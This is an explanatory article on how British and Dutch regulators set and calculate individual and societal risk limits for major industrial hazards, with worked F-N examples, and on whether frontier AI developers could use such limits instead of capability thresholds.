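# Individual and Societal Risk Criteria for Major Industrial Hazards, and Whether AI Developers Could Adopt Them

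## What individual and societal risk limits measure

Individual and societal risk criteria are numerical limits on the risk of death from major hazard installations, which are industrial sites where a single accident could kill many people, such as chemical works, fuel depots and nuclear power stations. A limit on individual risk caps the chance, per year, that the installation kills any given person who lives or works near it. A limit on societal risk caps how often the installation may kill many people at once. Regulators in Britain and the Netherlands have long used both. Both limits apply to the whole installation, so an operator must add together the risks from all the leaks, fires and explosions that could happen there before comparing the total with the limit.

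Some researchers want developers of advanced artificial intelligence to adopt limits of the same form, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommended that companies start to define them. Frontier AI developers are companies that build general-purpose AI models at least as capable as the most advanced in existence. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, reports that these companies' safety policies typically cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Koessler and colleagues noted that three early policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also covered autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act on its own. This raises the questions of how industrial limits bound the total risk from quite different hazards, and whether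 AI developers could use limits of that kind for theirs.

### Hazard, risk and frequency

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), separates hazard from risk. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) defines a hazard as the potential for harm that lies in the nature of a thing, and risk as the chance that the hazard will harm someone or something of value in a stated way. A tonne of chlorine is a hazard wherever it stands, but the risk depends on the tank, the people who run it, and who lives downwind. HSE admitted that the distinction is partly a matter of convenience. It preferred to treat storing fuel as the hazard because this leads to practical remedies, such as keeping less fuel, finding a safer one, or building a better store, although one could argue that the true hazard is the fuel and storing it is only a circumstance.

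HSE's earlier document *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) defines risk more strictly, as the probability of a particular unwanted event, either within a stated period or as the outcome of a stated situation. A risk figure is therefore meaningless unless the event and the period or situation are specified. Everyday speech is looser. HSE observed that when we say "that's risky" of a steeplechaser approaching a high fence, we mostly mean that a fall would be nasty, however likely it is.

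For major hazards the period is normally a year, and the figure is a frequency, the average number of times the event happens per year. A frequency of 0.01 per year, or 1 in 100, means one event a century over a very long run, though the event could happen in any year. If the chance stays the same every year, the event has about a 26% chance of happening at least once in thirty years and about a 37% chance of not happening in a given century. For events this rare, frequency and probability per year are practically the same number, and writers on industrial safety use the two words more or less interchangeably.

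The rarer an event is, the less an estimate of its frequency can rely on counting past cases. HSE's nuclear document lists the yearly chances of major events in Great Britain. Its figure for fires that kill ten or more people, about one a year, came from the historical record. For a railway accident that kills or seriously injures a hundred people, HSE gave about one in twenty years, although Britain had then gone thirty years without one. The figure for an air crash that kills 500 people in Britain, 1 in 1,000 per year, came from scaling down a handful of crashes worldwide. The figure for a major accident at the petrochemical complex on Canvey Island, on the Thames, was 1 in 5,000 per year, and it was built from expert judgements about component failures, local conditions and accidents elsewhere. HSE warned that some of these figures might err on the side of caution by a factor of up to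 ten.

### Individual risk

Individual risk is the chance per year that any accident at the installation kills a person at a given place. HSE thought a neighbour would ask about this risk to themselves and their family.

Individual risk depends on whose risk is measured. HSE used hang-gliding as an example. Averaging the deaths over the whole population would give a risk of one in twenty million, which is meaningless because most people never go hang-gliding. In HSE's tables, the risk for those who do was 1 in 670 per year. Similarly, people next to a factory would learn very little about their own risk from a county-wide average.

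For this reason the calculation usually concerns a hypothetical person in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as someone who lives at a certain spot, or who is in good health and works exactly forty hours a week. Real people can then compare their own circumstances with that person's. HSE also argued that if the figure followed actual individuals, an employer could lower it without making the workplace safer, by periodically replacing workers so that each spent only a short time near the danger.

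Figures of this kind normally count only deaths, which makes them easy to compare with the risks of traffic or lightning but leaves out other harm. The 1976 release of dioxins at Seveso, Italy, is not known to have killed anyone but may have damaged many people's health, and it would count as zero in a measure of deaths. A count of deaths also ignores how many years of life each person loses. HSE estimated that a fatal cancer caused by radiation typically takes about 15 years off a life, while a fatal accident takes about 35. It suggested either reporting the lost years next to the probability or giving the late deaths a weight of 15/35, about 0.43.

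### Deaths one by one and deaths all at once

Expected deaths per year are the sum, over all possible accidents, of each accident's frequency multiplied by the number of people it kills. A type of machine that kills one worker a year would have 1 × 1 = 1 expected death per year. A tank of toxic gas that kills a hundred neighbours once a century would have the same number, 0.01 × 100 = 1. Anyone who looked only at expected deaths would treat the two alike.

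The individual risks can differ greatly, though, because they depend on how many people are exposed. The table below uses invented numbers and assumes that everyone exposed faces the same risk.

| Source of danger | Fatal accidents per year | Deaths in each | Expected deaths per year | People within reach | Individual risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
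| Tank beside a town | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Tank in a large city | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Small store beside one cottage | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 in 100 |

The cottage has a hundredth of the expected deaths in the other rows, and no disaster will ever happen there. Yet its occupant has a 1 in 100 chance of dying each year, ten times the machine worker's. Only a limit on individual risk would prevent this. HSE traced such limits to a principle of equity, under which everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, so beyond some point a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits. Under the rival principle, regulators weigh the cost of each safety measure against the harm it prevents. This sets no upper limit on individual risk, so the occupant might go unprotected because protecting one person prevents little harm in total.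 HSE also noted that regulators who apply the equity principle strictly may end up relying on unrealistic worst cases and so impose disproportionate costs.

The city shows the opposite failure. Each resident has a one in a million chance of dying from the tank in any year, which HSE likened to the chance of being electrocuted at home, so no resident has much reason to worry about their own safety. But on average, a single accident will kill a hundred people in the city once a century. A developer could lower the individual risk further just by spreading the same hundred deaths at random over a larger population. A limit on individual risk doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't depend on how many people are exposed. HSE made the same point about railways, where the average risk to any one person may be low but the total risk to everyone affected still unacceptable, judging by the public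 response to a disaster.

Societal risk, which the Dutch call group risk, is the relation between how often accidents happen and how many people each one kills. Engineers usually draw it as an F-N curve, which plots the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people against N. The machine and the tank have quite different curves, because the machine never kills more than one person at a time and the tank kills a hundred.

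Not everyone uses the term this way. *Confusion over Risk Criteria* (Nicholls and Smith, 2020), written by two British risk consultants for chemical engineers, lists "potential loss of life" among the common synonyms for societal risk and describes multiplying deaths by frequency to get the expected deaths per year. By that measure the machine and the tank are equal again. HSE's own usage narrowed. In 1988 it used "societal risk" to mean the whole harm to society from a large accident. By 2001 it meant the concern that arises from many deaths in a single event, one part of a wider class of "societal concerns" that nuclear power and genetic modification also raised.

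To explain why a hundred deaths together should count for more than a hundred deaths apart, HSE began with people's attitudes. It observed that people take many separate accidental deaths less seriously than one event that kills as many, perhaps because everyone has to die somehow. It partly explained this by the other consequences of a disaster. Chernobyl killed people, but it also disrupted a region, destroyed a reactor and spread fear across borders. A large accident also raises questions about who was responsible and whether the authorities had done their job. In 2001 HSE added that a disaster can destroy trust in the regulator and the government even where the precautions had been very good.

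These reasons are sound as far as they go, but most of them concern the damage that accompanies the deaths, and an objector could fairly ask regulators to count that damage directly. If a regulator makes industry spend more to prevent a death from the tank than a death from the machine, the same money might have saved more lives at the machine. HSE did sketch a direct count, called the "detriment", which multiplies the value placed on an accident's human, monetary and political consequences by the accident's probability. But it conceded that there was no agreement on how to value these consequences, and fell back on estimating the chance that a given number of people die, leaving the other consequences to judgement. A societal risk limit therefore uses the number of deaths partly as a stand-in for harms that it does not measure.

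Nicholls and Smith write that many analysts turn first to individual risk, perhaps because it is the easiest measure to find in official guidance. For high-hazard events, they think societal risk is more appropriate and often the stricter test. HSE had sometimes used the risk to one person as a proxy for the risk to a whole population, because societal risk was hard to calculate. Its later *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for the British rules on major accident hazards, requires decision-makers to take account of both individual risks and societal concerns.

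### Risk limits and capability thresholds

A risk limit is a maximum likelihood, set in advance by a regulator or a company, for harm of a given severity. Under American aircraft rules, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The severity can be a number of deaths, a financial loss or an event such as a successful cyberattack. An individual risk limit caps the likelihood of one person's death. A societal risk limit normally sets a series of caps, with a lower frequency for a larger number of deaths. Both always limit estimated risk, so an installation can meet its limit and still explode the next day, and years without an accident prove little about an installation that exceeds its limit. British law also requires operators that meet the limit to keep reducing risk until it is "as low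 as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

Writers on AI often call a risk limit a "risk threshold" or "risk tolerance". Most AI developers instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer's policy requires extra safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. A capability threshold does not specify a likelihood of harm or a number of deaths. Whether anyone dies also depends on how many people would want to misuse the model, whether they have the skill and the means, and how well society has prepared, as Koessler and colleagues point out. In HSE's terms, a capability is closer to a hazard than to a risk. The nearest industrial equivalent would be a rule that any tank holding more than a certain quantity of chlorine must have a second wall. That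 may be a very good rule, but it does not specify how likely the neighbours are to die.

Koessler and colleagues note that OpenAI called the capability thresholds in its 2023 policy "risk thresholds", presumably because the company meant them to keep risk at an acceptable level. Capability thresholds are more practical because developers can test for capabilities, but Koessler and colleagues considered estimates of the risk itself still highly unreliable. They therefore advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for the time being and to use risk limits to help decide where to set them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that capability thresholds were still the usual practice two years later, whereas safety-critical industries use a combination of severity and likelihood.

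The difference matters most when adding up the risks from different hazards. An operator can add deaths per year from a fire to deaths per year from a gas leak, but the ability to explain how to culture a virus and the ability to break into a computer network have no common unit. A developer with a threshold for each may know that its model is below both and still have no figure for the combined danger.

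## How the risks of several hazards are added into one figure and one curve

Chlorine poisons people and a gas explosion burns or crushes them, so the two hazards, like a virus and a computer break-in, have no physical unit in common. Engineers can still add the risks of chlorine and gas explosions by converting each possible accident into a frequency and a number of deaths. In a quantitative risk assessment, an analyst lists the possible accidents, estimates how often each would happen, models its physical effects and counts the people within reach. Individual risk, the F-N curve and the expected deaths per year are three different sums over this list.

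A hypothetical chemical works has three possible accidents. A gas explosion would kill 60 people and has a frequency of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per year, or about 1 in 8,300 per year. A chlorine release would kill 100 people and has a frequency of 0.9 × 10⁻⁴, about 1 in 11,100. The most likely accident, an ammonia release, would kill 15 people and has a frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁴, about 1 in 3,300.

### From a list of accidents to a number of deaths

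Listing the possible accidents at a real site takes some work, because even a single storage tank can fail in many ways. It can get a hole of any size, split open, lose a pipe or overflow through its vents, and its roof can tilt and sink. Analysts using the official Dutch calculation method represent these failures with three cases: the tank loses its whole contents at once, loses them over ten minutes, or leaks through a hole 10 mm across. *Toepassingsgebied, uitgangspunten en beperkingen van het Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid en Safeti-NL* (2026), a note on the method by RIVM, the Dutch national institute for public health and the environment, explains that this limits the computing and that there are too few records of failures to support a finer division. RIVM also leaves out accidents that take more than a few hours to develop, because it assumes there would be time to evacuate.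 An example is a burning oil tank in which a layer of water at the bottom eventually boils and throws the burning oil out.

The next step is to assign a frequency to each accident. RIVM's *Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid Module I* (2020), the basic part of the Dutch calculation rules, gives standard values. For a tank that holds gas under pressure, these are 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year for losing everything at once, 5 × 10⁻⁷ for losing everything in ten minutes, and 10⁻⁵ for a small leak. The invented works is dangerous by that standard, since its chlorine release is ninety times as frequent as the loss of one tank's whole contents.

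The standard values assume that the company manages safety well. RIVM considers the link between management and the frequency of leaks hard to quantify, so companies may not use lower values for excellent management and need not use higher ones for poor management. It warns that the calculation does not reliably reflect the real risk where management is poor.

A release of flammable gas can end in several ways. Analysts lay these out in an event tree, a diagram with a branch for each way events could go, and multiply the frequency of the release by the probability of each branch. RIVM's *Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid Toelichting* (2025), the explanatory notes to the rules, covers an underground tank with more than ten tonnes of liquefied petroleum gas (LPG). The frequency of a sudden, complete release is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, and the gas ignites immediately in 70% of cases. Above ground,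 every immediate ignition would count as a fireball. Below ground, only 30% of them count, because no outside fire can heat a buried tank until it bursts. The frequency of a fireball is therefore 5 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.7 × 0.3 = 1.05 × 10⁻⁷ per year. In the 30% of releases without immediate ignition, the gas drifts before it ignites as a flash fire or an explosion, with a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.3 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per year. The remaining 2.45 × 10⁻⁷ has no effect in the calculation. RIVM chose the 30% fireball share to stay consistent with an older version of the software, rather than from measurements.

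The risk from a toxic gas depends heavily on the weather, so the Dutch software calculates day and night separately and uses six weather classes. The depth of air through which the gas can mix ranges from 50 metres in one class to 1,500 metres in another. The software also assumes flat, empty land, with no buildings to block or trap the gas. It assumes that a release lasts at most half an hour, because by then someone should have closed a valve or covered the pool of spilled liquid. RIVM is still investigating whether the half-hour limit is sound.

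The result is the chance of death at each point on the map if the accident happens. Suppose the wind blows from the chlorine tank towards a house a tenth of the time, and the gas would then kill half the people standing there. The chance of death at that house in a chlorine release is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Dutch calculations use a person who stands outdoors, unprotected, day and night, all year. Residents spend about 90% of their time indoors, so this normally overstates their risk. RIVM acknowledges that explosions are an exception. In its model, they are more likely to kill people indoors, because buildings collapse.

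The analyst needs to know where people are to turn chances of death into a number of deaths. A cloud that drifts over 200 people and gives each a 50% chance of dying would kill about 100. If the wind shifts, the same release might kill 3 people or 400, so a full calculation splits one release into many outcomes, each with its own frequency and number of deaths. For simplicity, the example of the invented works assumes that its chlorine release kills 100 people whatever the wind direction.

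### Three sums over one list

Here f is the frequency of an accident, p is the chance that it kills a person at a given place, and n is the number of people it kills. The sign Σ means "add up over all the accidents".

- Individual risk at a place = Σ (f × p)
- F(N) = Σ f, counting only the accidents for which n is at least N
- Expected deaths per year = Σ (f × n)

The table shows the sums for individual risk and expected deaths at the invented works. It uses one house where the chance of death is 0.02 in the explosion, 0.05 in the chlorine release and 0.01 in the ammonia release.

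| Accident | Frequency per year (f) | Deaths (n) | Expected deaths per year (f × n) | Chance of death at the house (p) | Contribution to individual risk (f × p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas explosion | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 60 | 0.0072 | 0.02 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Chlorine release | 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 0.0090 | 0.05 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Ammonia release | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 15 | 0.0045 | 0.01 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | | 0.0207 | | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

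The individual risk at the house is about 1 in 100,000 per year. British limits would place this in the tolerable region, but it is about ten times the Dutch limit. The chlorine release is the rarest accident, but it accounts for almost half of the risk because the gas reaches the house more easily. A house on the other side of the works would have different chances of death from these accidents and so a different total.

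Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, define individual risk more widely, as a person's risk from every hazard they are exposed to, at work and at home. A limit on one installation can apply only to the part that comes from that installation. Under either definition, the limit applies to a sum of risks, and Stanley and colleagues, who advise British chemical companies, often see this done wrong. An analyst who compares each accident with the limit separately could pass the explosion, the chlorine and the ammonia without noticing their total. Stanley and colleagues also point out that an accident with one victim usually threatens several people. If an accident always kills exactly one of five operators on a shift, and each is equally likely to be the victim, each operator's risk is a fifth of the accident's frequency.

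For the F-N curve, the analyst starts with the deadliest accident and works down, adding each new frequency to the total.

| Number of deaths (N) | Accidents that kill at least N people | F(N) per year | Roughly once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 15 | All three | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,000 years |
| 16 to 60 | Explosion and chlorine | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,800 years |
| 61 to 100 | Chlorine | 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 11,100 years |
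| More than 100 | None | 0 | Never |

On the graph this is a staircase that goes down to the right, with steps at 15, 60 and 100 deaths. The graph for a real site has hundreds of small steps, which look like a smooth curve. Engineers normally draw both axes on logarithmic scales, because the frequencies and the death tolls each span several powers of ten. They plot the frequency of N or more deaths because the frequency of exactly 73 deaths, for example, depends mostly on how finely the analyst divided up the accidents.

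The expected deaths per year are the area under the staircase, measured on linear scales: 15 × 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ + 45 × 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ + 40 × 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.0207. Very different staircases can have the same area, as the machine's and the tank's do.

### What the common unit leaves out

The risks can be added because every accident is measured in the same units. Once the analyst knows that a release happens 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ times per year and kills 100 people, the fact that the substance was chlorine no longer affects the arithmetic. But any harm other than death counts as zero, as with the dioxins at Seveso. If the invented works also had a solvent tank that drained into the river once every ten years and closed a town's water supply without killing anyone, all three sums would stay the same.

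Dutch calculations count only people who die within two or three weeks of exposure, so they leave out cancers that appear years later. RIVM traces this rule to a policy document from 1988–89, which required reasonable confidence that the exposure caused the death. The method does not count injured people separately either. Officials allowed for them when they set the limit, since an accident that kills people will also injure some. That is reasonable where injuries rise and fall with deaths, but it fails for an accident that puts a thousand people in hospital and kills nobody.

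An analyst could count other harms as well as deaths, for instance by treating ten serious injuries as one death, but there is no agreed way to value different harms, which was also the obstacle HSE met with its "detriment". Stanley and colleagues note that assessments of major accident sites can also consider environmental and commercial losses, but leave them out of their review.

### Accidents that trigger one another or share a cause

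The totals above treat the three accidents as separate events. If they are independent, this hardly matters, because the chance of an explosion and a chlorine release in the same year is only 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.9 × 10⁻⁴, about 1 in 90 million. It becomes a problem when one accident makes another more likely.

Suppose that a third of the gas explosions also burst the chlorine tank, which engineers call a domino effect. This adds a fourth possible accident at the works, an explosion with a chlorine cloud, with a frequency of 0.4 × 10⁻⁴ per year. It kills 160 people if the blast and the gas reach different groups. The frequency of an explosion alone falls to 0.8 × 10⁻⁴. The total frequency of explosions stays the same, but chlorine releases become more frequent, because explosions now cause some in addition to the 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ that start on their own.

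Suppose instead that the chlorine and ammonia tanks share a cause of failure. An earthquake with a frequency of 0.3 × 10⁻⁴ per year would break both, and the original estimates for both tanks already include it. Each release is then as frequent as before, but some happen on the same day, and a double release kills 115 people.

| | Separate accidents | A third of explosions burst the chlorine tank | An earthquake breaks both toxic gas tanks |
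|---|---|---|---|
| F(15) | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| F(60) | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| F(100) | 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| F(115) | 0 | 0.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| F(160) | 0 | 0.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.0207 | 0.0247 | 0.0207 |
| Individual risk at the house | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 11.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

If the frequency of each release is right, the expected deaths are the same however the releases are linked, and individual risk barely changes. The links do change the F-N curve, especially at its right-hand end, which shows the worst disasters. An analyst who overlooks the earthquake would get the expected deaths and individual risk right but wrongly conclude that the works can never kill more than 100 people at once.

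Under Module I of the Dutch rules, analysts normally ignore domino effects within a site unless the failure of one installation would clearly cause another to fail. RIVM gives the example of two LPG tanks so close together that if one bursts, the other probably will too. The analyst then assumes that each sudden failure releases as much as the larger tank holds, rather than the combined contents of both.

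Causes from outside the site get more attention. If aircraft crashes would add significantly to the standard frequency of a catastrophic failure, as they might under an airport's approach path, the analyst must raise the frequency of sudden failure accordingly. The same applies to a tank within reach of a blade thrown from a wind turbine. The standard frequencies do not include floods, earthquakes or hurricanes, and analysts may leave these out if the installation meets current standards of good practice. This relies heavily on those standards, because a flood could damage several tanks at once.

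The total excludes sabotage and terrorism. RIVM argues that their likelihood is hard to estimate and changes from year to year with the geopolitical situation, which makes it unsuitable for decisions about where to build houses. It adds that an attack could be seen as part of the country's general risk of terrorism rather than a risk the company creates. It acknowledges that attacks happen, citing one on a Dutch gas station at Ravenstein. AI developers could not copy this exclusion, because deliberate misuse is one of their main hazards.

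### A calculation prescribed by law

Since 2008 the Dutch government has prescribed one computer program, Safeti-NL, supplied by the company DNV, for calculating the risks of companies with dangerous substances. According to RIVM, the country's first quantitative study of such companies, in 1981, covered six in the Rijnmond, the industrial area around Rotterdam. Detailed guidelines followed in 1999, but a comparison two years later found that consultancies still reached different results. The government then held a tender for a single program. It wanted results to depend less on who did the calculation, and it wanted experts to argue about the method once, at national level, instead of with every permit application.

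The analyst enters the site boundary, the tanks, pipes and pumps inside it, the prescribed accidents for each, and a representative weather station. The program models the releases and adds up the risks of all the accidents. It then draws an F-N curve and a map with contours, which connect places with the same individual risk. Only the curve requires data on where people live, so a new housing estate can raise the curve but does not move the contours.

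RIVM considers the method suitable for drawing safety zones uniformly, but not for predicting the gas concentration or heat at a particular spot in a town. The models are based on a limited number of often small-scale experiments, and analysts apply them to much larger releases and to other substances.

New versions of the software can change the result even if nothing changes at the site. Before the state adopted the 2025 version, a consultancy tested a nearly identical one on 59 companies, 40 of which it had picked because their substances made them likely to be affected. According to the explanatory notes to the Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management's *Regulation of the State Secretary for Infrastructure and Water Management* (2024), the area inside the contour for one in a million per year grew for 19 of the 59. Only one vulnerable building was inside a new contour, so the ministry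 judged the effect on business to be negligible.

The ministry does not adopt every improvement right away. RIVM explains that some new findings, for example about how poisonous a substance is, could disrupt planning decisions or require changes at existing sites, so an up-to-date version of the method can exist alongside the one required by law. Analysts have little freedom to correct for this. Module I let them propose a lower frequency for a tank with a feature such as an advanced heat shield, if they supported it with case histories or an analysis of possible faults, but the 2026 note states that the legislation does not allow departures from the prescribed frequencies or software.

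No single program covers everything. RIVM's *Risk calculation methods* lists separate programs for the transport of dangerous substances and for some pipelines, and acknowledges that comparable situations can therefore lead to slightly different results. RIVM has started to study whether the models can be harmonised.

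## The British limits and the tolerable region

In Britain, HSE compares the calculated total with an upper limit and a much lower level, below which it does not usually ask for further risk reduction. It calls the range between them the tolerable region.

The framework began with Sir Frank Layfield's public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1986 he recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He thought that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, but that the public had too little information to judge it. HSE published the first version in 1988 and revised it in 1992, after Michael Barnes's inquiry into a proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point. In 2001 HSE extended the framework from nuclear power to all the workplace risks it regulates.

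HSE distinguished "tolerable" from "acceptable" risks. People are prepared to take an acceptable risk more or less as it is, whereas they live with a tolerable risk because they want the benefits and trust that someone is controlling it, and they expect it to be reduced further where possible.

### Three regions

HSE draws the framework as a triangle in which risk increases towards the top. The top is the unacceptable region, where HSE would rule out an activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. The bottom is the broadly acceptable region, where risks are about as small as the ones people treat as trivial in daily life. In the tolerable region between them, an operator may run a risk if it has assessed the risk properly, reduced it as low as reasonably practicable, and reviews it periodically in case new knowledge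 or techniques allow a further reduction.

The scheme uses three principles. Equity governs the unacceptable region. Utility, which weighs costs against the harm prevented, predominates in the other two regions. The third principle, based on technology, holds that an operator has done enough once it uses state-of-the-art controls, whatever the circumstances. HSE thought this unworkable on its own, because it could require furniture makers to keep their factories as clean as those that make medicines.

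In the framework, the technology principle supplements the other principles in all three regions, mainly through good practice. At a minimum, HSE expects operators to follow recognised good practice, even when they calculate that the risk is low. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, for example, the operator must fit one even if people use the machine only briefly.

HSE found few activities that the law had banned because their risks could not be controlled well enough. For example, regulations in 1967 banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because exposure to it is very hard to limit. A few other activities were banned because of societal concerns, such as employing people under 18 in certain work with lead. HSE also allows for exceptions, since emergency crews may have to take an intolerable risk for a short time to save lives.

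### As low as reasonably practicable

The test for ALARP comes from Edwards v. The National Coal Board (1949). The court held that an employer must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The employer may leave a measure out only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and must prove this.

HSE's guidance for inspectors of major hazard sites put this as two questions for the operator: what more can I do to reduce the risks, and why have I not done it? The operator must adopt any measure that makes sense on engineering grounds unless it can show gross disproportion. HSE does not consider whether the operator can afford the measure.

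Operators sometimes make the comparison in money. In 2001 HSE used a benchmark of about £1 million for preventing one death, or twice that for a death from cancer. This meant that the average person would pay about £10 to reduce their chance of death by 1 in 100,000, and HSE stressed that it was not the value of a life. By 2008 the benchmark was about £1.65 million. The cost of a measure divided by its benefit is called the proportion factor. HSE assumed that an operator in the tolerable region should be prepared to spend at least as much as the benefit is worth, which is a factor of 1, and a good deal more when the risk is close to the upper limit. It mentioned a suggested maximum factor of 10, but conceded that it was unclear how the factor should rise from 1 to 10.

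Suppose the operator of the invented works could buy equipment that halves the frequency of chlorine releases, from 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.45 × 10⁻⁴ per year. Each release kills 100 people, so the equipment would prevent 0.0045 expected deaths per year, or 0.09 over twenty years. At £1.65 million per death, the benefit is about £150,000, ignoring discounting and any damage avoided. With a factor of 10, the operator would have to buy the equipment if it cost up to about £1.5 million, but with a factor of 2, only if it cost up to about £300,000. The choice of factor changes this limit about as much as a fivefold error in the frequency would.

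HSE does not treat cost-benefit analysis as decisive. In 1992 it warned that such analysis can give an impression of spurious precision and present the public with an "impenetrable 'black box'". Its nuclear inspectors had found only limited use for it, mainly because they could not estimate rare, severe accidents accurately enough. In many cases HSE relies on good practice instead, assuming that those who adopted it struck the right balance between cost and risk at the time.

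### The limits on individual risk

HSE's figures for a person's yearly chance of death are as follows.

| Chance of death per year | Meaning in HSE's framework |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit for workers |
| 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit for members of the public |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for members of the public near a new nuclear power station (1992) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Boundary of the broadly acceptable region, for workers and the public |

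HSE based the limit for workers on the risks workers already ran. A yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any substantial group in British industry ordinarily accepted, and only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots exceeded it. HSE thought the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower, and set it at 1 in 10,000, which happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. HSE chose 1 in a million as the broadly acceptable level because it adds very little to the ordinary risks of life.

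The figures are partly a matter of convention, and Barnes proposed different ones. He wanted a limit of 1 in 5,000 on the average risk to workers at a nuclear plant. HSE preferred to use this only as a check for managers, because a plant's average depends on whether it includes contractors and staff who do not work with radiation. Barnes also proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public near Hinkley Point. HSE adopted this as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, because they could meet it, but kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for large plants in any industry.

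The nuclear benchmark of 1 in 100,000 per year applies to the combined risk from the small amounts of radiation a station releases in normal operation and the much larger amounts it could release in an accident. HSE estimated that each of these gave people living nearby a risk of about 1 in a million per year or less. It concluded that the combined risk would be at or near 1 in a million for most neighbours, might be near the benchmark for some, and could be slightly above it for a handful.

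For chemical works too, the limits apply to total risk. In *Key elements of risk decisions in the control of major accidents hazards*, Rushton (2003), who worked for HSE, explained its view that risk criteria apply to all the risks that one operator controls and that a given person or group is exposed to. He added that a worker's total also includes ordinary dangers, which are rarely negligible for the more active workers in the process industries. The risks from fires and toxic releases are therefore only part of what counts towards the 1 in 1,000 limit for workers.

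HSE says these limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 12,984 in farming and forestry, 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 388,565 in services, all far below the 1 in 1,000 limit. According to HSE, the limits were derived from the activities that are hardest to control and reflect international agreements, and most British industries do much better. HSE added that activities with such high individual risks usually cause wider public concern, which often matters more to the decision. These rates are averages, though, so small groups of workers could still exceed the limit.

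At the invented works, the risk of 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ at the house is about a tenth of the limit for the public and ten times the broadly acceptable level. The operator must therefore show that the risk is ALARP.

### Canvey Island and the limit on societal risk

The limit on societal risk goes back to Canvey Island, where HSE surveyed the potential for industrial installations to cause a major accident affecting people living nearby. The survey led to safety improvements. HSE then calculated that the chance of an accident capable of causing more than 1,500 casualties was about 1 in 5,000 per year. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

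In 1992 HSE compared this with the Thames Barrier, which protects London from flooding. The barrier's specification required the chance of a freak tide overtopping it to be less than 1 in 1,000 per year. HSE inferred that when society has little choice but to accept the risk of a major disaster, it tolerates a chance of at most 1 in 1,000 per year and would like 1 in 5,000 or less. When society has some choice, as with nuclear power, it might reasonably demand an even lower risk.

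In its 2001 document, HSE proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people should be regarded as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 per year. The limit applies particularly where there is some choice about accepting the hazard, such as when a large chemical site continues to operate next to a housing estate.

A committee that studied the transport of dangerous substances in 1991 also started from Canvey, and took the just tolerable level to be 500 deaths at 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE's figure is much stricter, at 50 deaths for the same frequency. In 2001 HSE attributed this figure to Canvey too, without explaining the difference. One guess is that HSE was applying its earlier view that society can demand a lower risk where it has a choice.

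HSE thought it reasonable to apply the Canvey level elsewhere because the hazards were similar, and because public inquiries, ministers and Parliament had all examined the Canvey figures. This gives the limit better political backing than a number chosen by engineers alone. But it is based on one decision about one place, where the installations already existed. Ministers may have tolerated the risk there because removing it would have been costly, and people in another town might reasonably object to accepting the same level of risk. HSE said that the criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It called them guidelines to interpret with common sense rather than rigid benchmarks.

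### What counts as one activity

The limit of 1 in 5,000 covers what HSE calls a "single major industrial activity". A footnote defines this as "an industrial activity from which risk is assessed as a whole". The examples are a cross-country pipeline, a railway line that carries dangerous goods, and all the units where one company makes or stores chemicals "in one location or within a site boundary". The operator of the invented works must therefore add up the risks from the gas explosion, the chlorine release and the ammonia release before applying the limit.

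The definition also means that two companies with neighbouring works each have their own limit, so the people between them could face twice the accident frequency that HSE would tolerate from one. The Canvey figure, by contrast, covered all the island's installations together.

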